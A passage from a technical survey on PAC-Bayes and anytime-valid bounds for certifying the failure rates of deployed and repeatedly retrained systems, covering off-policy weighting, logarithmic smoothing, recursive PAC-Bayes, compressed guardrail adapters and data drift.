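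The estimation error depends on the variance of the difference between the weighted rewards of the best action and another action. At most one of these rewards is nonzero in any round, so the squared difference equals the sum of their squares. Each square has an expected value of at most $1/\varepsilon$, so the variance summed over $t$ rounds is at most $2t/\varepsilon$, the bound that Seldin and colleagues use.

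For a bandit without contexts, the estimation error is therefore about $1/\sqrt{t\varepsilon}$, ignoring logarithms. Setting this equal to $K\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon=K^{-2/3}t^{-1/3}$ and a total regret of order $K^{1/3}t^{2/3}$. The Hoeffding-Azuma inequality gave a weaker rate of $K^{1/2}t^{3/4}$, and the best possible worst-case rate is $\sqrt{Kt}$. With 10 actions and a million rounds, the three expressions are about 21,500, 100,000 and 3,200.

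The paper on contextual bandits states the same rate, $K^{1/3}t^{2/3}$, but with its recommended $\varepsilon = (Kt)^{-1/3}$, exploration alone contributes cumulative regret of order $K^{2/3}t^{2/3}$.

Its main contribution is a better KL term. There are $K^N$ ways to assign an action to every context, so a uniform prior gives a KL term of up to $N\log K$. Seldin and colleagues instead use a prior that favours policies with few distinct actions, which bounds the KL term by

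$$N\,I(S;A)+K\log N+K\log K ,$$

where $I(S;A)$ is the mutual information between context and action. It is zero if the policy ignores the context, and at most $\log K$. With 100 contexts and 20 actions, the uniform prior gives up to 300. The new bound is 152 for a policy that always takes the same action, but 452 for one that uses all 20 actions equally often and picks them by context. The prior thus helps only when most of the context is irrelevant.

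They compare their method with EXP4.P, an algorithm for adversarial rewards whose regret is of order $\sqrt{KtN\log K}$. EXP4.P's regret grows more slowly with $t$, but it needs about $K^{N+1}$ operations per round, which is infeasible for 100 contexts, while the new algorithm needs about $K$.

In a simulation with 100 contexts, 20 actions and four million rounds, the best action in each context succeeded 60% of the time and every other action 50%. The algorithm beat running a separate bandit for each context, except when each of the 20 actions was best in some context, and then it did almost as well. The authors describe their bound on per-round regret as meaningful after one million rounds in the simplest problem and after four million in every problem. A bound below 1 is non-trivial for rewards in $[0,1]$, but no policy in this simulation can have a per-round regret above 0.1.

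Flynn and colleagues tested the regret bounds with 10 actions and 10,000 rounds. The algorithms suggested by the PAC-Bayes analysis did much worse than two standard ones, EXP3 and UCB1. Their regret bounds were more than ten times the actual regret and worse than assuming the maximum regret in every round. Simulations suggest a variance bound of $2Kt$ for EXP3. If that were proved, EXP3's regret bound would be about 4,500, compared with an actual regret of about 415. Seldin and others later proved a rate of $\sqrt{Kt}$ for EXP3 with a finer variance analysis, but Flynn and colleagues leave open whether PAC-Bayes can use it.

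### Which bound is tightest on logged data

PAC-Bayes bounds did better at evaluating and choosing policies from a fixed log. Flynn and colleagues compared lower bounds on a policy's expected reward, which are equivalent to upper bounds on its failure rate. They tested the bounds on 1,000 logged rounds of a bandit without contexts, 10,000 rounds of a contextual bandit whose best policy is a linear function of the context, and four classification data sets turned into bandits, where the policies were neural networks. For each bound, they found the posterior that maximised it.

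They compared the Hoeffding-Azuma and Bernstein bounds with the kl bound for a constant failure rate. Here they applied the kl bound to rewards and inverted it either numerically or with Pinsker's inequality. Weighted rewards can exceed 1, so they multiplied these rewards by $\varepsilon$ before applying the kl bound and divided the result by $\varepsilon$. The numerically inverted bound gave the highest guarantees, and the policies chosen with it also earned the most reward. The guarantees fell quickly as the number of actions grew from 2 to 50, but the number of context features had less effect.

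Flynn and colleagues plot these results, but the formulas give an idea of the gaps. Their bandit without contexts has 1,000 rounds, uniform logging and a best action with an expected reward of 0.8. Suppose the posterior puts all its weight on that action, the estimate is exactly right, and $\delta=0.05$. With the best $\lambda$ for the two bounds that have one, the bounds guarantee the following rewards.

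| Bound | 2 actions | 10 actions | 50 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| kl, inverted numerically | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Bernstein, variance at most $1/\varepsilon$ | 0.65 | 0.41 | below 0 |
| Hoeffding-Azuma | 0.71 | 0.29 | below 0 |
| kl with Pinsker's inequality | 0.67 | 0.11 | below 0 |

With two actions, the Hoeffding-Azuma bound is the tightest in this calculation, because the rescaled reward has nearly the largest possible variance and only the kl bounds contain a $\log(2\sqrt n)$ term. With 50 actions, only the inverted kl bound is nonvacuous.

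In the experiments, fixing $\lambda$ in advance gave better Bernstein bounds than using a grid or splitting the sample, because the bound was nearly flat around its best $\lambda$ whenever the log was large enough for the bound to be useful. Learning the prior from part of the log worked best in the contextual problem. More elaborate constructions gave no improvement, and two of them gave guarantees below −3 for rewards that cannot be negative.

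For the neural networks, Flynn and colleagues learned a prior from half of the log and maximised the inverted kl bound on the other half. On one data set of handwritten digits, the policy's expected reward was 0.94 and the guarantee was 0.91. The guarantee is close enough to the reward to be useful, although each guarantee holds only at one sample size.

### Clipping and the direction of the bound

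A single tiny propensity can ruin all of these bounds. The oldest remedy is to clip the weights, replacing $w_i$ with the smaller of $w_i$ and $1/\tau$, so that $\tau$ takes the place of $\varepsilon$ in the bounds. In Flynn and colleagues' tests, clipping didn't help when the logging policy was uniform, but it improved both the guarantees and the chosen policies when the logging policy favoured good actions and gave the others a probability of about 0.01.

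Clipping makes every weighted quantity smaller, so it underestimates rewards, which is harmless in a lower bound on the reward. It is unsafe if the operator weights failures instead, because it then underestimates failures. With a limit of 5 in the worked example, the 15 failures on hard requests count as 75 instead of 150, and the estimated failure rate falls from 2% to 1.25%.

She could weight successes, as the literature does, but this greatly increases the variance. B's weighted success has a variance of 4.4 per round, compared with 0.155 for its weighted failure, because nearly every hard request B answers adds 10 to the total. Weighting rewards is natural in online advertising, a common application, because clicks are rare, but for a system that rarely fails it makes more sense to weight losses.

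### Logarithmic smoothing

Clipping is abrupt, and a smoother alternative gives tighter bounds. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, derived one bound for a whole class of modified weights and then searched for the modification that makes it smallest. When their bound uses only the first two moments of the data, the best choice is clipping at $1/\lambda$. When it uses all moments, the best choice leaves the weights unmodified and puts the weighted reward $X_i=w_ir_i$ inside a logarithm:

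$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1\lambda\log(1+\lambda X_i).$$

Each term is close to $X_i$ when $X_i$ is small and grows only logarithmically when $X_i$ is large. With $\lambda=0.1$, a weighted reward of 1,000 contributes 46. The variance of the estimate is at most $1/(\lambda n)$, however small the propensities are.

The logarithm comes from a betting argument. If the true expected reward is $s$, the factor

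$$\frac{1+\lambda X_i}{1+\lambda s}=1+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda s}\,(X_i-s)$$

has conditional mean 1, so it is a betting factor for someone who bets that rewards will exceed $s$. As with costs that have no upper limit, such bets work for weights of any size but give only lower bounds on the mean. They cannot show that weighted failures are rare.

Multiplying the factors gives a martingale for each policy, so the master theorem applies. Using $\log(1+\lambda s)\le\lambda s$ then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $t$ and $\rho$,

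$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\,s(\theta)\ge\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^t\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\frac{\log(1+\lambda X_i(\theta))}{\lambda}-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda t}.$$

In the worked example, with a KL term of 10 and the best $\lambda$, this guarantees a success rate of at least 86.9%, or a failure rate of at most 13.1%. The second-moment version gives a failure rate of at most 13.9%. Both are well above the 5.9% that the operator got by weighting failures, but that figure relied on her knowing that no propensity was below 0.1.

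### Logs from a policy that keeps changing

Sakhi and colleagues assumed one fixed logging policy. Haddouche and Sakhi (2025), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, extended the bound to systems whose operators repeatedly retrain the policy on the whole log and redeploy it. The latest policy makes each batch of $m$ decisions, and the bound holds simultaneously after every batch, as in the inequality above. The KL term always measures the distance from the original prior, so the bound adds no extra penalty for each retraining.

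Their algorithm minimises this bound after each batch. They prove that its excess risk shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ decisions if every policy in the class gives the best action at least a fixed probability $C^*$ in every context. They set $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$ to get this rate, so the rate holds only at one sample size chosen in advance, unless the operator adds a mixture or a grid of $\lambda$ values.

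Haddouche and Sakhi also point out that the bound's variance term doesn't vanish even when the logging policy is already optimal. If the system always plays the target policy and succeeds 99% of the time, the smoothed bound still has a margin of 5 percentage points after 10,000 rounds with a KL term of 10. This is because the bound's variance term is the mean square of the rewards, 0.99, while their variance is only 0.0099. They propose a second algorithm with an adjusted estimator that converges faster under further conditions. In their experiments, the sequential algorithms did substantially better than learning from a single batch.

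An adjustment that works for successes and failures alike is the doubly robust estimate, which Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, include in their confidence sequences. The analyst first predicts the loss of each action from earlier data. She then uses the target policy's predicted loss and adds a weighted correction for the prediction's error on the logged action:

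$$\sum_a\theta(a|x_i)\,\hat\ell_i(x_i,a)+w_i(\theta)\left(\ell_i-\hat\ell_i(x_i,a_i)\right).$$

The propensities cancel as before, so the estimate has the right mean even if the predictions $\hat\ell_i$ are poor. Good predictions reduce its variance. With perfect predictions in the worked example, the variance is 0.151, whether the operator counts failures or successes. This is a large improvement on 4.4 for successes but barely better than 0.155 for failures, because even a perfect prediction of a 3% risk doesn't tell her which requests will fail.

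Waudby-Smith and colleagues allow the logging policy to adapt and the target policy's value to change over time. They also give confidence bands for the whole reward distribution, which an operator could use to bound how often severe errors occur as well as the average loss. Their intervals hold for a given target policy, while PAC-Bayes bounds also cover a policy chosen by searching the log. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) addresses the related task of finding the best policy.

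### Conditions on the log

Each of these inequalities bounds the failure rate that a target policy would have had on contexts like those in the log. If the contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the policy has the same failure rate on future requests. Three violations of the assumptions matter most in practice.

The log contains no information about actions that the logging policy never took. Suppose it never used B on hard requests. The weighted failures then come only from easy requests, as if B never failed on hard ones, and B's estimated failure rate is 0.5% when the truth is 2%. Weighting successes instead errs on the safe side, because the hard requests then count as failures and the estimated success rate is only 49.5%. The average weight can reveal the problem, because the weights $w_i$ have mean 1 if the logging policy gives a positive probability to every action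 the target might take. Here they average 0.5.

Wrong propensities cause similar errors. Flynn and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the logging policy. But if another component sometimes overrides that policy's choice, the recorded probabilities are wrong. If the log records 0.2 for B on hard requests when the true probability was 0.1, each of those failures counts as 5 and the estimate is 1.25%. No PAC-Bayes term accounts for this error, and more data don't reduce it. The average weight here is 0.75, so the same check would detect the error, but errors that offset each other across contexts can leave the average at 1. The safest course is to have the system draw its actions at random from stated probabilities and record those probabilities at the time.

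The hardest case is when actions change later contexts. Suppose B's answers are short, so users come back with harder questions, and the share of hard requests rises from 50% to 80% once B answers everything. B's failure rate in deployment is then 2.6%, although the 2% estimated from the log is correct for the logged requests. The weighted losses minus their conditional means still form a martingale difference sequence, but those means depend on contexts that the logging policy helped to create.

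Weighting whole conversations instead of single decisions would account for this, but the propensities multiply. Ten decisions in a row, each with a propensity of 0.5, give a weight of 1,024. At a propensity of 0.1, the weight is ten billion, and no log of realistic size would give a useful certificate.

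## Certifying a system that is retrained on its own deployment data

An operator who retrains her system on the failures she finds uses the same deployment log twice, to change the system and to certify it. Whether she needs a PAC-Bayes bound depends on how she obtained the version she wants to certify.

### Frozen, selected and retrained systems

If nobody changes the system while she monitors it, the KL term is zero and an ordinary confidence sequence is enough. In the running example of 100 failures in 10,000 checks, the betting bound gave 1.46%.

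Suppose instead that she has $m$ finished versions before the first check, such as different prompts or threshold settings, and uses the log to choose among them. A uniform prior makes the KL term at most $\log m$. Fifty versions add 3.9 and raise the certificate to 1.57%, and a thousand add 6.9 and raise it to 1.65%. This term is added only once, however often she changes her choice. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, treat the same situation as a multiple-testing problem. They test whether the risk of each setting in a given finite list exceeds a chosen limit, and use e-processes to reduce the number of labels the tests need.

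A retrained system is not on such a list. Its weights depend on the log and could have taken almost any value, so the operator can't divide $\delta$ among the possibilities. She needs PAC-Bayes for this case. The master theorem of Chugg and colleagues allows a different posterior each evening, so she can retrain whenever she likes, by any method, and the same $\delta$ covers all the versions.

She can avoid the KL term even here if she accepts a weaker statement. In each round she records the loss of whichever version was live. That version was fixed before the round began, so the gaps between conditional risk and loss still form a martingale difference sequence, and she has only this one sequence to bound. With $\lambda=0.2$ in the observed-squares bound, 100 failures in 10,000 checks give an upper bound of 1.27% on the average risk of all the versions that were live. That average would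 hardly change if last night's retraining doubled the failure rate.

### What each update requires

To certify the new version itself, the operator has to score it on all the earlier observations, including those she trained it on, because the failures she counted in operation came from previous versions.

For a classifier, the work is mostly computing: the certifier runs each new version on all the archived inputs and compares its answers with the labels she already has. If she retrains after every 1,000 checks, a hundred retrainings require about five million scorings. A system that writes text or takes actions is harder to certify because the new version produces outputs that nobody has checked. She must check them, trust an automatic grader, or reweight the logged decisions by their propensities, which widens the margins.

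The guarantee also assumes that each request is handled by a fresh predictor drawn at random from $\rho_t$. If she draws one set of weights and keeps it, the certificate bounds only the average failure rate over the draws she might have made. By Markov's inequality, the chance that her draw fails at more than twice the certified rate is at most one half, which is a weak bound. For yes-or-no decisions, she could instead use a majority vote weighted by $\rho_t$. Whenever the vote is wrong, predictors with at least half of the posterior probability are wrong, so the vote fails at no more than twice the certified rate.

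For a neural network, she has to estimate the posterior's average loss by sampling, so she must add a margin for sampling error. If 1% of 10,000 draws fail and she allows a 1% error probability for the sampling, she puts 1.33% into the PAC-Bayes bound instead of the observed 1%.

### How the KL term grows

Let the prior be a Gaussian centred on the launch weights $w_0$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and let the posterior be the same Gaussian centred on the current weights $w_t$. Then

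$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\nu)=\frac{\|w_t-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With a million weights and $\sigma=0.01$, moving every weight by 0.0001 gives a KL term of 50. Moving each of a billion weights by the same amount gives 50,000. Doubling $\sigma$ divides the term by four, but the noisier predictors may fail more often.

Over a long deployment, the certificate depends mainly on whether the KL term grows more slowly than the number of checks. Suppose the operator retrains after every 1,000 checks and each retraining moves the weights by $4\sigma$, so that the KL term is 8 after the first retraining. If each move is at right angles to all the earlier ones, the KL term is $8k$ after $k$ retrainings. If the weights keep moving in the same direction, it is $8k^2$. If they stay at a distance of $4\sigma$ from the launch weights, it remains 8. The table gives the certificates from the betting bound, assuming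 that each new version fails on 1% of the whole log.

| Checks | Retrainings | Frozen system | KL term stays at 8 | New direction each time | Same direction each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.7% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 10.9% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 58% |

In the fifth column, the certificate stops improving because the KL term grows by 8 with every 1,000 checks. In the last column, more data make it worse.

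Chugg and colleagues illustrate changing posteriors with Gaussian process classification, where the predictor is the sign of a random function. The prior is a distribution over functions whose kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. After $t$ observations, let $K_t$ be the matrix of prior covariances at the observed inputs, and let the posterior there have mean $K_t\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. The divergence between the two distributions over functions reduces to one between two ordinary Gaussians:

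$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\nu)=\frac12\left[\log\frac{|K_t|}{|\Sigma_t|}+\mathrm{tr}\left(K_t^{-1}\Sigma_t\right)+\mu_t^{\top}K_t\mu_t-t\right].$$

They use this in their kl bound with time reversed. For independent, identically distributed data, the bound therefore holds for the whole sequence of posteriors at every sample size. The prior stays fixed, and the KL term is recomputed from launch onwards.

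How fast the KL term grows depends on the kernel, as two extreme cases show. If the function's values at different inputs are independent under the prior, $K_t$ is the identity matrix. A posterior mean of 1 and variance of 0.5 at each point then add about 0.6 to the KL term per observation, or about 6,000 after 10,000 observations, which makes the certificate useless. If the function has nearly the same value everywhere, the data only have to determine one number. With a posterior mean of 1 and variance of $1/(1+t)$, the KL term is about $\frac12\log t$, or 4.6 after 10,000 observations.

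### Newer priors and restarts

The obvious remedy is to measure the distance from a more recent model by sample splitting. The operator trains this model, which serves as the prior, on the first $s$ checks and computes the bound from only the later ones.

Whether she gains from a newer prior depends on when the weights moved, and the gain is largest once training has begun to settle. In the new-direction case at 10,000 checks, centring the prior on the weights after 5,000 checks halves both the KL term and the sample, and the certificate rises from 2.94% to 3.05%. In the same-direction case, the KL term falls from 800 to 200 and the certificate from 10.9% to 6.9%. If nearly all of the movement came early, with a KL term of about 80 for the first half of the log and 2 for the second, the certificate falls from 2.9% to 1.8%.

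She can repeat this at every update. She counts the original launch as update 1 and gives the bound that starts at update $k$ an error probability of $\delta/(k(k+1))$, the series that Chugg and colleagues use for changes of prior. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the bounds then hold simultaneously at every sample size, however many updates there are. Each bound starts its wealth process afresh, with a new prior and no past data, to avoid the problem seen in the coin game.

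The error budget adds little to the numerator, only $\log132=4.9$ at the tenth retraining and 9.2 at the hundredth. Discarding data loosens the certificate far more. With 50 fresh checks and no failures after the tenth retraining, the restarted bound gives a certificate of 19%. After 1,000 checks with 10 failures, it gives 3.4%.

She can keep the older bounds, however, and report whichever bound is lowest, because they all hold simultaneously. If she freezes the system after the tenth retraining in the new-direction case, the bound from the original prior is the tightest at first, and the restarted bound becomes tighter after about 1,600 fresh checks. The original prior therefore gives her a usable certificate on the day of an update.

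If she knows in advance that she will use $N$ priors, including the original, equal shares are better. With twelve priors, the penalty is then $\log12=2.5$ for each, compared with 5.0 for the twelfth prior in the unlimited series. Chugg and colleagues allow changes of prior only for forward supermartingales. Their kl bound uses a reversed record, in which a prior built from the early observations isn't determined at later times, so the averaging step fails.

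### Recursive PAC-Bayes

Both remedies discard what the operator knew about the earlier model. A prior trained on 50 observations and one trained on 50,000 enter the bound in the same way. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, found a way to keep that information. If $\pi$ is the earlier distribution over models and $\rho$ the new one, then for any number $\gamma$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}R(\theta)=\left(\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}R(\theta)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}R(\theta)\right)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}R(\theta).$$

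The last term has the same form as the left side, so the same trick applies to it again.

Split the log into two blocks and let $\pi$ depend on the first. To bound the risk of $\pi$ the analyst can use both blocks, because relative to an original prior $\pi_0$ the distribution $\pi$ is itself a posterior, and posteriors may depend on the data. To bound the bracket, called the excess loss, she uses $\pi$ as the prior and only the second block. With $T$ blocks, step $t$ uses blocks $t$ to $T$ and an error probability of $\delta/T$, and the bounds combine as

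$$B_t=\mathcal E_t+\gamma_tB_{t-1},$$

where $\mathcal E_t$ bounds the excess loss at step $t$. The factor $\gamma_t$ may depend only on blocks before $t$.

For losses of 0 or 1, the observed excess can take four values: $-\gamma$, 0, $1-\gamma$ and 1. It varies little if the two models tend to fail on the same inputs. An ordinary kl bound can't exploit this low variation, and according to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), using one would destroy the advantage of working with excess losses. Wu and colleagues therefore write the excess as a weighted sum of three yes-or-no variables, which indicate whether it reaches 0, $1-\gamma$ and 1, and apply a kl bound to each.

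The experiments used two image collections of 60,000 training examples each, handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The predictors were neural networks with Gaussian weights, and $\gamma$ was $\frac12$. The early blocks were small; with eight blocks, the first had 469 examples and the last had 30,000. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Digits: test error | Digits: bound | Clothing: test error | Clothing: bound |
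|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior fixed without data | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Prior from half of the data | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| The same, with excess loss against a reference model | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, 2 blocks | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, 4 blocks | 10.9% | 20.3% | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Recursive, 8 blocks | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

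On the digits, the KL term fell from about 1,850 at the second step to about 18 at the eighth. The first step's bound was 61%, but its weight in the final bound is 1/128, so it adds only about half a percentage point. The final bound of 15.8% is, up to rounding, the sum of the last step's excess bound (7.4%) and half the previous bound (8.3%). More steps with the same excess bound would lower it only to 14.8%, because with $\gamma=\frac12$ the recursion converges to twice the excess bound. The randomised networks are also weak classifiers compared with ordinary networks, which misread under 2% of these digits.

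The recursion may not help at all when failures are rare. Suppose 10,000 checks are split into two blocks of 5,000, the earlier model has a KL term of 80, and the new one has a KL term of 2 relative to it. Each fails on 1% of inputs, and they fail together on 0.8%. The earlier model's bound is 2.95% and the excess bound with $\gamma=\frac12$ is 1.25%, so the new model's bound is 2.7%. Using the earlier model as a prior and ignoring the first block gives a bound of 1.8%. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 lowers the excess bound by $0.012\gamma$ but adds $0.0295\gamma$ from the earlier model's bound, so the best choice is $\gamma=0$, which means no recursion. Wu and colleagues note that excess losses are more efficient to bound when the loss itself is not close to zero, but the operator's loss is close to zero.

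The theorem also assumes independent, identically distributed data, with the total sample size and number of blocks fixed in advance. The bound at every step uses data through the final block, so the theorem gives its bounds only at the end of the planned period and provides no running certificate. Wu and colleagues leave sequentially arriving data with an externally imposed partition to future work. The decomposition is an identity and doesn't depend on the sample size. If the analyst replaced each step's kl bounds with time-uniform betting bounds and gave step $t$ an error probability of $\delta/(t(t+1))$, the argument would hold at every sample size, because each step's prior is fixed when its block begins.

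| Method | Checks it uses for the new version | Penalty | When it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prior throughout | all | distance from the launch model | every sample size |
| Prior from the first $s$ checks | those after $s$ | distance from the model at $s$ | every sample size after $s$ |
| Restart at update $k$ | those since the restart | distance since the restart, plus $\log(k(k+1))$ | every sample size |
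| Recursive PAC-Bayes, as published | all for the first step, later blocks for later steps | the distance covered at each step, plus $\log T$ | one planned sample size |

### Retraining with short descriptions

An operator who wants to deploy one fixed model, rather than draw models at random, needs a posterior that puts all its weight on that model. With a Gaussian prior, the KL term is then infinite. If the model is one of countably many, each with a finite code, a suitable prior makes the KL term finite and roughly equal to the code length in bits times $\log 2$.

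In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) apply this idea to guardrail models, which are language models that decide whether another model's output is safe. They freeze the base model and train an adapter, a small set of numbers that adjusts the weights of each layer. They then round each of these numbers to a few bits. Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, so one 2-bit number per layer takes 64 bits. The usual scheme also stores a 16-bit scale for each layer, which adds 512 bits. Sharing one scale among all the layers reduces the total from 576 bits to 80.

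A prior that favours short codes needs a few more bits to encode the length, so the KL term is at most $91\log2=63$ for the 80-bit adapter and 410 for the 576-bit one. With 100 errors on 10,000 labelled examples, the formula gives certificates of 2.7% and 6.9% for the two adapters. Choosing among 50 training configurations adds 6 bits, which increases the KL term by 4.2. Across five guardrail models, four benchmarks and two loss functions, the shared scale gave the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations. The adapter's complexity affected tightness more than the base model's size did.

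This suits repeated retraining because the KL term never exceeds 63, however many times the operator retrains, as long as every new adapter starts from the same frozen base and fits in 80 bits. A judge also avoids the scoring problem, because the operator can rerun it on archived outputs that people have already labelled. Lamb and colleagues use a fixed-time bound, but the betting bound with the same prior also gives 2.7% at 10,000 examples and holds at every other sample size.

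These certificates require the examples to be independent draws from one distribution, so the monitored model's weights, system prompt and decoding procedure must stay the same, as must the distribution of users' prompts. If the operator uses the judge's verdicts to retrain the monitored model, she has to compute a new certificate. The base model must not have been trained on the certification data, so a vendor's update trained on logs containing that data would invalidate the prior.

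Prompts are another kind of short description. A uniform prior over prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives a KL term of 230, which is too large for a useful bound from a few hundred examples. If the prior gave the chosen tokens an average probability of about one in twenty, the term would be 60. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative priors to get non-vacuous bounds for optimised prompts.

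### Monitoring during training, and robots

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) covers training runs in which the analyst monitors the bound, decides when to stop and picks a checkpoint. Its guarantee holds for any posterior and at any data-dependent stopping time after a minimum sample size. The proof applies a fixed-time bound at each sample size, then takes a union bound within each epoch and across epochs. In an epoch of 8,192 sample sizes, dividing the failure probability equally among them adds 9.0 to the KL term. A supermartingale argument would avoid this addition.

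In robotics, the published certificates still concern frozen systems. Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, trained control policies for five simulated walking machines, froze them and ran each for 100 episodes. They then used Recursive PAC-Bayes to certify a network that predicts the policy's discounted return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting less. The certificate bounds the squared error of that prediction, not how often the machine falls over. Successive states in an episode are strongly correlated, so they thinned the data to make the independence assumption more plausible, though thinning doesn't guarantee independence.

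Within these limits, six steps of the recursion on the simulated humanoid gave bounds about as tight as the non-recursive bounds achieved with twice as many observations. Tasdighi and colleagues do not certify a policy while it is still learning. That would require training the policy on the bound itself, which they leave to future work.

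## What a certificate says when the data drift

A frozen system can get worse because its users and their requests change. The martingale bounds stay valid when this happens, since they allow the risk to differ from round to round. But they do not bound the chance that the next request fails, which is what an operator cares about most.

### The past average and the next request

Take a single frozen system with $k_t$ failures in $t$ checks. For a fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the observed-squares bound states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $t$,

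$$\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^t\mu_i\le\frac{k_t}{t}+\frac{a(\lambda)\,k_t+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda t}.$$

The left side is the average of the conditional risks in rounds 1 to $t$, so it does not include $\mu_{t+1}$, the risk of the next request. A PAC-Bayes version averages over the posterior and adds the KL term, but it still covers only those rounds.

Suppose the system fails on 1% of the first 9,000 requests and then, after its users change, on 5% of the next 1,000. The average risk over all 10,000 requests is 1.4%, so a certificate that it is at most 2% is correct. With 140 failures, $\lambda=0.2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 1.7%, and an operator with a 2% target would deploy the system more widely, even though it now fails on 5% of requests.

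The average takes longer to react after a longer good period. In the example, it passes 2% after 3,000 requests at the new rate. If 90,000 good requests had come first, it would take 30,000 requests at that rate. GLIDE's *Monitors* warns of this inertia and suggests averaging over only the most recent batches.

An average can likewise hide errors on a group of requests. *Bet on Features* (2026) audited a forecasting model on store-sales data by checking how often sales fell below the forecast quantiles. Audits of the overall frequency rarely rejected the forecasts near the middle of the distribution, but audits that took account of promotions and Saturdays found errors specific to those days.

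### Why λ has to stay constant

If $\lambda_i$ varies from round to round, the bound controls a weighted average of the risks, with weights proportional to $\lambda_i$. When the risk changes over time, the choice of $\lambda_i$ therefore determines which average the certificate bounds.

If $\lambda_i$ falls like $1/\sqrt i$ in the example, the last 1,000 requests have 5.2% of the total weight instead of 10%, and the weighted average risk is 1.2%. The certificate then bounds a number even further from the present risk of 5% than the plain average is. Chugg and colleagues therefore keep $\lambda$ constant when the risk may change, and use separate bounds over epochs to make the margin shrink.

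Betting bounds have a related problem, because each game tests one claimed rate $m$ in every round. Suppose a system never fails in odd rounds and fails 2% of the time in even ones, so that its average risk after every even round is exactly 1%. A bettor testing $m=1\%$ stakes nothing in even rounds and bets as much as she can on success in odd rounds, which multiplies her wealth by $1/0.99$ each time. After 299 odd rounds she has more than £20 and rejects 1% and every higher rate, so her certificate is below the true average.

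The universal portfolio ignores the order of the observations, so it cannot exploit this pattern. Its PAC-Bayes bound also assumes a constant mean, so when the risk may drift, the operator should use the observed-squares bound instead.

### Why the next risk has no bound without an assumption

A better inequality cannot remove the difficulty. Suppose a rule computes a number $U_t$ from the first $t$ observations and that, for every possible process, $\mu_{t+1}\le U_t$ with probability at least 95%.

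For any process, we can construct a second one that is identical for $t$ rounds and then fails with certainty in round $t+1$. The logs of the first $t$ rounds have the same distribution in both processes, so $U_t$ does too. In the second process $\mu_{t+1}=1$, so $U_t$ must be at least 1 in at least 95% of logs. The same must be true in the first process, even if it has never failed. The rule is therefore no better than one that ignores the data and reports 100% with probability 95%.

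More data do not help, because the argument holds for every $t$. It also applies to the average risk over the next thousand requests. To certify future risk, an operator has to assume something about how future data resemble past data.

### When the drift is slow

One such assumption is that the risk changes by at most $\Delta$ per round. The operator then uses only the last $w$ rounds. The risk $j$ rounds ago differs from the next risk by at most $j\Delta$, so the window's average differs from it by at most $\Delta(w+1)/2$. With $L=\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log(1/\delta)$, the Hoeffding margin for $w$ rounds is $\sqrt{L/(2w)}$, and the total error is about

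$$\sqrt{\frac{L}{2w}}+\frac{\Delta w}{2}.$$

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w=\left(\frac L2\right)^{1/3}\Delta^{-2/3},\qquad\text{error}=\frac32\left(\frac{L\Delta}{2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For $\Delta=10^{-6}$, the risk can rise by one percentage point in 10,000 requests. For a frozen system with $\delta=0.05$, the best window is 11,400 requests and the error is 1.7 percentage points. A KL term of 10 raises the best window to 18,700 requests and the error to 2.8 points, provided that the drift limit applies to every predictor in the posterior.

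The observed-squares bound does better when failures are rare. The table assumes a frozen system, $\delta=0.05$ and the best $\lambda$. The last two columns are for a system that fails about 1% of the time.

| Largest drift per request | Window, Hoeffding | Error, in points | Window, observed squares | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-8}$ | 246,000 | 0.4 | 85,000 | 0.13 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 11,400 | 1.7 | 4,500 | 0.64 |
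| $10^{-4}$ | 530 | 8.0 | 300 | 3.6 |

These figures hold for one date chosen in advance. An operator who wants a separate window every evening for a year can divide $\delta$ by 365, which raises the 1.7 points to 2.5.

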